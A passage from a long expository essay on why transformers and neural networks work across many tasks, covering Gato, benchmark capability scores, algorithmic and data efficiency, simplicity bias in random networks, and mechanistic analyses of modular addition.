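Reed and colleagues turned everything into one long sequence of tokens. They split text into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, divided images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and represented button presses as whole numbers. They passed continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, through a function that squeezes large values together, then rounded the results to one of 1,024 levels. The loss counted only text and actions, so Gato learned which button to press next without having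 to predict the next image. Different tasks can look alike on the screen, so the researchers put a demonstration of the same task before a quarter of the training sequences and showed Gato a successful example first at test time.

Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. On the hardest level of BabyAI, in which an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, it scored 75%. Two systems trained only on that level had scored 77% and 90%.

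These results are impressive for one set of weights, but they provide little evidence that the network can discover how to do a task. For the simulated tasks, Gato learned to imitate recordings of specialist agents, each of which had learned its own task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only the episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could achieve. On Atari the specialists still outperformed Gato, and a version trained on Atari alone beat human scores on 44 games, nearly twice as many as Gato did. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across its tasks. A network that stored several hundred separate policies would produce much the same results.

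Nearly three years later, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the policy with the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. Training such agents from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so some researchers had begun to build on models already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted one such model to robot manipulation, navigation, video games and operating computer and phone interfaces. On a task in which a simulated robot has to find and pick up objects, the adapted model succeeded 83% of the time in scenes it had not encountered before, outperforming a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. Across many benchmarks it beat or came close to specialist systems, which Gato had often failed to do.

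### A single score for many abilities

The breadth of general-purpose models is now so ordinary that researchers study it statistically. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover such things as research-level mathematics, repairing software and predicting the motion of objects in pictures. They gave every model m one number for its capability, C, and every benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

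score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on average.

Models could improve on every benchmark at once without having one general ability. If each generation has more weights and more data of all kinds, a collection of unrelated skills will also improve together, just as a large library tends to have more books than a small one on every subject, though the books have nothing to do with each other. The formula's errors also show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a benchmark that uses images, which Ho and colleagues read as weak evidence that companies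 aim at different abilities.

### What researchers change for each task

The architecture stays nearly the same from one field to the next, but several other things change:

| Task | Form of the input | Training data | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in Reed and colleagues | Pieces of words | Web pages, books, news, code | Predicting the next piece |
| Protein folds, in Lu and colleagues | One of 25 amino-acid symbols per position | Proteins with known folds | Choosing the right fold |
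| Atari games, in Reed and colleagues | Image patches and button numbers | Play by specialist agents | Pressing the button the specialist pressed |
| Stacking blocks, in Reed and colleagues | Camera images and joint readings | About 400,000 successful attempts by an earlier agent | Making the same movement |

People make these choices, and in doing so they build in knowledge about the task. Cutting an image into patches builds in the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. In experiments by Rothermel and colleagues, a transformer trained from scratch recognised 77.8% of photographs when it received them in patches and 62.0% when it received them one pixel at a time, although the photographs in the second case had also lost their colour. Gato processes its image patches with a small network of a type that engineers designed for images.

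Rewards are harder than input formats to classify as part of the learning recipe or part of the data. After a language model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores its attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this purpose, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each environment has its own tasks and scoring rule. The scoring rules do the same job as a loss, so they arguably belong to the recipe, and in that case a production recipe is far longer than Karpathy's 200 lines. If we count the environments as data instead, the recipe stays short, but the data then includes a lot of deliberate human design.

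The training that follows text prediction matters a great deal for capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives the losses that the company's models reached in predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses, yet they reached 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the single capability score (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Learning to predict a great variety of text is therefore only part of what makes current models capable.

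### Many small improvements

Karpathy's comment that everything outside his short program "is just efficiency" raises the question of how large the efficiency gains have been. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. In 2026 Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, although a commenter replied there that the very strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning.

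Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of this progress. They assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute F, plus a term b for everything else:

C = k log F + b

To find k, they compared small and large models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of the same generation share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain because k differed a lot between the three generations. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

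If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, a five-year-old recipe needs nearly 8,000 times as much computing power as a current one to get the same result. In principle this is just a difference in efficiency, but no company could make it up by buying more chips.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* makes a similar point with a fable about sorting lists. Insertion sort, which puts items into their correct places one by one, can sort a list of any length, so sceptics who say it will never manage a million items are wrong. But it needs about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million items in random order, while quicksort needs fewer than 30 million. Each program fits in about a dozen lines. Large gains in efficiency therefore show that the first short algorithm to work was far from the best one, but they don't prove that the better algorithm is long.

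Ho and colleagues' b includes everything except compute, so the gains called algorithmic also include those from better data, such as a cleaner collection of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations from different years and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from recipes covers six years of changes to the architecture, optimiser, initial weights, learning-rate schedule and other settings. It works out at about 24% a year, which is what one would expect from many modest refinements.

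These models were tiny, trained with one ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, and the balance may be different in large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many refinements help more as training grows. One example is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. In Davidson's illustration, which uses invented numbers, this design might save 10% at a small scale but make a very large run four times as efficient.

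Kaplan's claim seems to contradict the view of Amodei, from the same company, that clever new methods matter little. The two are easier to reconcile if much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, since Amodei lists the quality and breadth of data among the things that matter. If so, the short program contributes less to the growth in capability than the argument from generality implies.

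### Three explanations of breadth

Transformers may work on so many kinds of tasks because training finds a single procedure and reuses it everywhere. Training may instead build a large store of narrow skills, with the data determining which ones. Or the tasks themselves may resemble each other, so that a learner suited to one is suited to the rest. All three explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions about transfer.

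If a network contains one reusable procedure, training it on one field should help it in fields that look unrelated, it should pick up a new task from little data, and its size should matter less as tasks are added. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* observes that storing a separate solution for each task takes more capacity as tasks become more varied, while a method that adapts to each new task takes a constant amount. Rothermel and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this explanation, at least for GPT-2, because frozen layers that contained such a procedure should not lose so clearly to training from scratch. Larger models might do better. Lu and colleagues raised the accuracy of their frozen model on photographs from 68.2% to 72.1% by using a 36-layer version, and Rothermel and colleagues confirmed that size helps. Transformers can also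 acquire a general way of learning from examples in their input when researchers train them on large families of tasks for that purpose.

Eric Michaud and colleagues gave the idea of a store of skills a mathematical form, the quantization model. It is an attempt to explain scaling laws, the finding that loss falls as a power law when models, data and compute grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes this as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In the quantization model, knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which a network either has or lacks, and networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose that the kth most useful piece is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A network that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

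Σ k^−(1+a), summed over all k > n, which is roughly n^−a / a

This is a power law in n. If every piece takes up about the same number of weights, it is also a power law in the size of the network. With a = 0.1, ten times as many pieces reduce the remaining loss by about 21%. The total loss falls smoothly, even though the network learns each piece abruptly, because a large body of text involves so many pieces.

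On this account, a skill helps only with tasks that need it, and a network will be weak at whatever is rare in its data. Gato fits this description quite well. But scaling laws alone can't confirm the account, because a single general method can produce a power law too. If we approximate a smooth curve with n straight segments, for example, the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², though the method stays the same as n grows.

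If transformers instead work across fields because the tasks share structure, transfer should depend on which two fields we compare, as it did when training on text helped with proteins and training on images did not. Two networks could also each succeed in their own field without sharing any weights or mechanisms, because the same bias suits both fields. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real datasets are compressible supports this explanation, but compressibility is a very general property. A sharper test would need to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from text and images.

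### Rival architectures and the limits of the bitter lesson

If the tasks and the data explain most of the transformer's success, other architectures should work too. The language models Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM carry information forward without attention. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. These other models keep a summary of fixed size and update it with each new token, as recurrent networks did before 2017. They have performed nearly as well as transformers of similar size but have not clearly surpassed them.

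Some people conclude that architectural details hardly matter and that most of the gains come from scale. Others reply that all these networks may share a limitation, since they all learn by gradient descent from much the same text. Similar performance can't settle this disagreement or show that the networks work alike inside. A network that stores its input in a fixed summary of a million bits can't retain ten million random bits, so a transformer has an advantage in principle on tasks that require exact recall of a very long input. Such tasks may be too rare to show up in an average loss over ordinary text.

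The choice of architecture also matters. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, matched the transformer on digits and on photographs split into patches. On photographs fed in pixel by pixel, it scored 11.7%, barely above the 10% of random guessing, while a transformer reached 42%. They also tested networks with frozen random weights. In those tests, the LSTM matched the transformer on digits once it was given two features that transformers have, position vectors and shortcuts that let information skip layers. It still scored only 10.6% on the pixel task, against the transformer's 36.1%. So part of the transformer's advantage came from components that can be added to other designs, and part came from attention or something closely tied to it.

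Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which make good use of computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. It doesn't follow that every general method will succeed with enough computing power. A network that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next is as general as a transformer, but nobody has got comparable results from one at any practical scale. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves because engineers programmed that search. A network could in principle learn to carry out the same search with its weights, but it might do so extremely inefficiently.

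The same worry once applied to language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of steps for each token, however hard the problem is. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them make many passes through the same layers on a hard problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Reasoning models are still transformers, but their training objective is different. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower, so better prediction alone was not enough to match o3.

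## Whether neural networks favour simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues argued that neural networks work on many kinds of problems because the networks tend towards compressible functions and most real problems have compressible answers. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They can look for it before training, because a network with random weights already computes a function of its inputs.

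Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, a search through the weights will probably end at a simple function, whatever the search method. The parameter-function map, which matches each setting of the weights to the function it computes, is therefore the thing to study.

### A network small enough to count

Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and switches on if the total is above zero. The network outputs 1 if at least one unit is on. If weights and offsets can only be −1, 0 or 1, each unit has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible settings, and the network has 27 × 27 = 729.

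A unit stays off for every input in 12 of its 27 settings. With an offset of −1, it can switch on only if both weights are 1, so it always stays off in the other 8 settings. With an offset of 0, it always stays off if neither weight is positive, which adds 4 more. The network always outputs 0 if both units always stay off, which happens in 12 × 12 = 144 settings. In another 228, it always outputs 1. Just over half of the network's settings therefore give a constant function.

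Parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. To compute it, one unit has to switch on only for the input 10 and the other only for 01. Exactly one setting of a unit produces each behaviour, and the units can swap roles, so 2 of the 729 settings compute parity. If the settings were split equally among the 16 possible functions of two bits, each function would have about 46.

The imbalance grows if the output unit also has adjustable weights and an offset. Of the 19,683 possible settings, 16,558 then give a constant function and 10 give parity. Most changes to the weights leave a constant function unchanged, while the network computes parity only if nearly all the weights are right.

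### Sampling larger networks

Nobody can count the settings of a realistic network, but we can draw weights at random and see which functions the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. The network can represent almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

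Some functions came up repeatedly. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated, from how frequency fell with rank, that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. They measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, and every frequent function had low complexity. The distribution they drew the weights from made little difference.

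These results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning comes from efficient codes, which give short codewords to common messages. A codeword of about 20 bits is enough to identify a function with probability 2^(−20) to anyone who knows the network's layout and the sampling rule. So a likely function can't be complex, provided the layout itself takes few bits to state. Ordinary networks meet this condition because their learning recipes are short.

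The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions to be rare. As Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, it also doesn't prove that a network has any bias at all, so we need the experiment to show that.

### Turning the bias down

A network with a simplicity bias might still generalise well for some other reason. To test this, researchers had to weaken the bias and see whether performance suffered, which is hard to do with the most common type of network. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a network of 10 layers with 40 units each. Their activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, was an S-shaped curve called tanh. With tanh, a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias.

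They trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance. When the target was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a standard deviation of 8. The first group usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the second usually settled on a more complex one. When the target was very complex, both groups did badly.

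The wide networks were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and the network is as likely to produce some 100-bit function as some 20-bit one. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the 100-bit functions as a group are 2^16 (about 65,000) times as likely as the 20-bit ones. In the narrow networks, the two effects nearly cancelled.

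Training data then shift the balance between levels of complexity:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

Here m is the number of training examples and ε is the error rate of the best functions at complexity K. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 12% chance of fitting 20 random examples and about a 1.5% chance of fitting 40. Mingard and colleagues used this formula to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks find, and the predictions were close for several targets and training set sizes.

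They also trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. A wider spread of initial weights or more layers again led to more errors. When they corrupted some of the labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a narrow spread of initial weights lost part of their lead. The full calculation was impossible for networks of this size, so the evidence here is that the results resemble those from the small case.

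### Architecture or gradient descent

For a long time the usual explanation for simplicity bias was gradient descent, which might steer networks towards simple solutions as it adjusts their weights. Randomly sampling weights involves no gradients, so the bias it reveals must come from the architecture. That bias could still be irrelevant to trained networks if gradient descent led to quite different functions.

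The training method doesn't seem to have much influence on which function the seven-bit network learns. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training found each function with an estimate of that function's share among the random parameter settings that fit the training data, and the two agreed closely. They tested only one target function, and used variants of gradient descent because the plain method never reached zero errors. Mingard and colleagues' formula is further evidence, because it succeeds without including anything about the training method.

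In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) discuss an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that used no gradients. Networks that happened to fit the training data generalised about as often as networks trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with a different loss, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, that architecture produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless. They also started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and the function did not stay complex during training.

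Gradient descent may matter more in large models. Mingard and colleagues aimed to explain why oversized networks generalise at all, and they expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

### What sets the bias

Some common parts of a neural network make it favour simple functions, while others make it favour complex ones. *Neural Redshift* tested networks with random weights and two inputs, plotting each network's outputs over a grid of points as a grey image. A function counted as simple if its image was smooth and complex if it was finely detailed. With ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the images stayed smooth whatever the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine, greater depth and larger weights made the images much more complex.

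The difference comes from how each function responds when its input is scaled up. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by ten makes the output ten times as large but keeps its shape the same. Multiplying the input of a sine by ten makes it oscillate ten times as fast, and doing the same to tanh turns its gentle slope into a sharp step.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removes the effect of weight size on the complexity of the functions a network produces at random. Residual connections, which let information skip a layer, lower that complexity. Operations that multiply internal values together, as attention does, raise it. Layer width does not affect it, so a wider network can represent more functions after training without being more likely to produce a complex one at random.

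A transformer combines parts of both kinds. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with its own random weights, and found them relatively compressible. Replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler. They always chose the most probable token, which tends to produce loops and probably explains some of the compressibility, but it can't explain the differences between activation functions.

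If designers can adjust the bias, the usual setting may not suit every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched automatically for better activation functions in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed that function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

The search gained almost nothing on image classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended near GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that many transformers already use. When networks had to output the class number as a quantity for the same images, the learned activation functions did clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In such tables, a small change in the input, such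 as Saturday becoming Sunday, can change the answer abruptly. The largest gains were on 22 arithmetic tasks, including modular addition, where one activation function learned on all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

The bias can also lead a network to the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues joined pictures of digits to photographs so that either half was enough to predict the training label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits and scored 10%, chance level, when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted the networks towards the photographs, but with long enough training they drifted back to the digits, the simpler feature.

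These results suggest that neural networks match the world partly because engineers chose designs that do. Researchers tried many designs and kept the ones that did well, often on images. The breadth of neural networks is still impressive, but we see it in the designs that researchers kept, and the usual bias of those designs hurts performance on some ordinary tasks.

### Transformers and single-bit changes

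Work on transformers often measures simplicity by sensitivity. For a function f of n bits, this is the average number of single bits whose flip would change the output:

I(f) = Σ Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)], summed over i from 1 to n

The probability is over random inputs x. For functions of seven bits, the values are:

| Function | Sensitivity | What it takes to describe it |
|---|---|---|
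| Always 0 | 0 | One line of code |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | One line of code |
| Majority of the bits | About 2.2 | One line of code |
| Typical random function | About 3.5 | A list of about 128 bits |
| Parity | 7 | One line of code |

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this question. In 2023 Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learning functions of bits lean towards low sensitivity, meaning that flipping one input bit rarely changes the output, and that they do so more than LSTMs. Hahn and Rofin added theoretical and experimental support in a 2024 paper on why sensitive functions are hard for transformers. The standard hard case is parity, which flips whenever any bit changes. Part of the difficulty comes from attention. If attention spreads its weight evenly over n positions, changing one of them moves the average by only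 about 1/n, so later steps must amplify a difference that shrinks as the input gets longer.

Low sensitivity helps when inputs contain errors. Peters and colleagues computed each label from a clean string of bits, then randomly flipped some of the bits before giving the string to the network. When the label was the majority value of five relevant bits in a string of 20 or 40, the median of 300 transformer runs beat the best of 300 LSTM runs. Transformers also learned the parity of four relevant bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did.

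Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are unusual, however, because the function that produced the labels is also the best way to predict them from the noisy inputs. This isn't true of most functions. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. When the noisy input is 111, the chance that the clean string was also 111 is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the best guess is 0. The best guess is also 0 for every other input, so a learner that minimises its errors should learn to ignore the input.

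Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits. Transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but mostly failed to find the true function. The data favour a simpler function in such cases, so this failure alone doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. For a cleaner test, they built a function for which a much less sensitive alternative was about equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers converged on the alternative. When the loss also rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward had about the right strength. These effects occur only at fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

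In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with plain multilayer perceptrons on parity. Only half of the input bits counted towards the parity, and the network had to work out which ones. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both kinds of network learned the 16-bit version perfectly. They had seen about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs and got the rest right, which a network that only memorised its examples could not do.

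With ten times as many examples and the same number of steps, the perceptron solved the 22-bit version, but the transformer's test accuracy on 18 bits fell from 76% to 50%, which is chance. The transformer had failed even on its training examples, so the problem was slow learning rather than a poor choice among functions that fit. When Paren raised the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer solved the 18-bit version perfectly. On 22 bits, it still reached only 70% with 240,000 examples.

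In the noisy versions of these tasks, transformers handled noise better and perceptrons handled long inputs better. The comparison is rough because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron and different training settings, and all the networks were far smaller than commercial models.

### Low sensitivity is not a short program

A "simple" function can be one that a short program computes or one that a network learns easily, and parity shows that these differ. A program for Paren's task needs some fixed code plus a list of which bits to include in the parity. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, so the list takes about 14 bits to specify. For 11 out of 22, it takes about 19. By Kolmogorov's measure, the task the transformer failed is therefore barely more complex than the one it solved.

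So the experiments show that transformers favour functions that are smooth, insensitive to small changes in input, or easy for a standard compressor to shorten, but not that they favour short programs. These properties tend to go together, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures of complexity were correlated, though each missed some regularities. But some functions are short to state and still change abruptly, including many in arithmetic and cryptography.

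A preference for short programs may instead come from keeping a network's weights small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity (2026)* argues that minimising the overall size of the weights already gives a strong preference for algorithmically simple functions. Many training recipes include weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. But this preference doesn't help if training can't reach the simple solutions, and Paren's transformers struggled with long parities even though they were trained with weight decay.

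Even a perfect preference for short programs would not limit how complex a trained model becomes, because the preference only decides between functions that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a standard set of photographs and found that networks could memorise them in not much more time than they needed for the true labels. The set has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, so a random labelling takes about 166,000 bits to specify, and any function that reproduces it is almost certainly at least about that complex. Text lies between random labels and a simple rule, because it mixes general patterns with particular facts of the kind Lillicrap and Kording described.

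## Algorithms recovered from small trained transformers

The experiments on simplicity bias mostly examine the functions that networks compute. When a network is small and its task has a known short solution, researchers can also study the weights to work out what procedure they implement. Modular addition is one of the tasks they have studied most closely.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock face, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 instead of 12 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, their network had to output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on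 the rest.

The network was a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors and a 512-unit multilayer perceptron. Each integer was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 61 comes after 60.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. It uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and places the number a at an angle of wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. In other words, each increase of 1 in a adds k/113 of a full turn. The vector for a contains the cosine and sine of this angle. Attention and the perceptron then combine the vectors for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

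cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point we reach by turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b. Going all the way round ends at the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

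The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

Take 60 + 70 with k = 14. The angle for 60 is 840/113 of a turn, which is seven full turns and 156.1 degrees. The angle for 70 is eight full turns and 242.1 degrees. The cosines are −0.914 and −0.468, and the sines are 0.405 and −0.884. The first identity gives

(−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786

This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, and 17 is the number that lies at 38.2 degrees on this circle.

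A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the wrong answers 9 and 25 score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

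The procedure takes far less information to describe than the weights do. The network has more than 200,000 weights, which take up over 3 million bits at 16 bits each. A list of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. The procedure takes a few lines of code, plus about 30 bits to specify the five frequencies.

### From memorising to generalising

The network did not learn this procedure straight away. It soon answered all its training questions correctly but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

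The change inside the network was gradual, although the switch looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measurements. One was the loss with only the five final frequencies kept in the output, which shows how well the circular procedure works on its own. The other was the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

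During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, it developed the circular procedure and gradually came to use it on the training questions, although accuracy on new questions hardly changed. In the last phase, up to about step 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared from the weights. Accuracy on new questions jumped during this phase, after the general procedure was in place.

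Weight decay, which favours small weights, probably causes the switch from memorisation to the circular procedure. The circular procedure gets the same answers with smaller weights, so the network can lower its weights without losing accuracy. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the switch. With enough training data, performance on the training questions and the new ones improved together, with no delay.

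He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced how the frequencies arise in a simpler network without attention. They used remainders after division by 23, and each of the network's 512 units ended up responding to a single frequency. Each unit's signal is noisy, but the noise cancels when the network adds up many units. The random starting weights determine which frequency a unit ends up with. All frequencies are weakly present at first, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others.

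This analysis describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that it assumes the frequencies it should explain, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seem to solve the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both worked with remainders after division by 59. The standard transformer appeared to add angles as Nanda and colleagues described, a method the paper calls the clock algorithm.

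The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two vectors before they reach the perceptron. It places a and b on a circle as before, but then takes their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on.

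The midpoint lies at half the combined angle, or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The final scores of the two algorithms are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the pizza algorithm fails when that distance is zero. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, and the network cannot tell the two pairs apart even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was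 91.4%, and adding three more that work best for the difficult pairs raised it to 100%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how adaptable the attention was, from fixed to fully learned. The networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks switched only when attention was more adaptable. The training data stayed the same, so a small change to the architecture was enough to change which algorithm the networks learned.

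Most of the networks didn't clearly fit either description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those solutions for later work.

### One algorithm or several

In two 2025 papers, overlapping groups of researchers argued that the variety is superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer perceptrons all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when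 divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

The exact theorem doesn't help with 113, which is prime, but an approximate version does. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart have almost the same angle, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full cycle of 113. This is why 9 and 25 scored almost as well as 17. Units with this frequency in effect compute a rough remainder after division by 8. Other frequencies give other rough remainders, and only the right answer is consistent with all of them.

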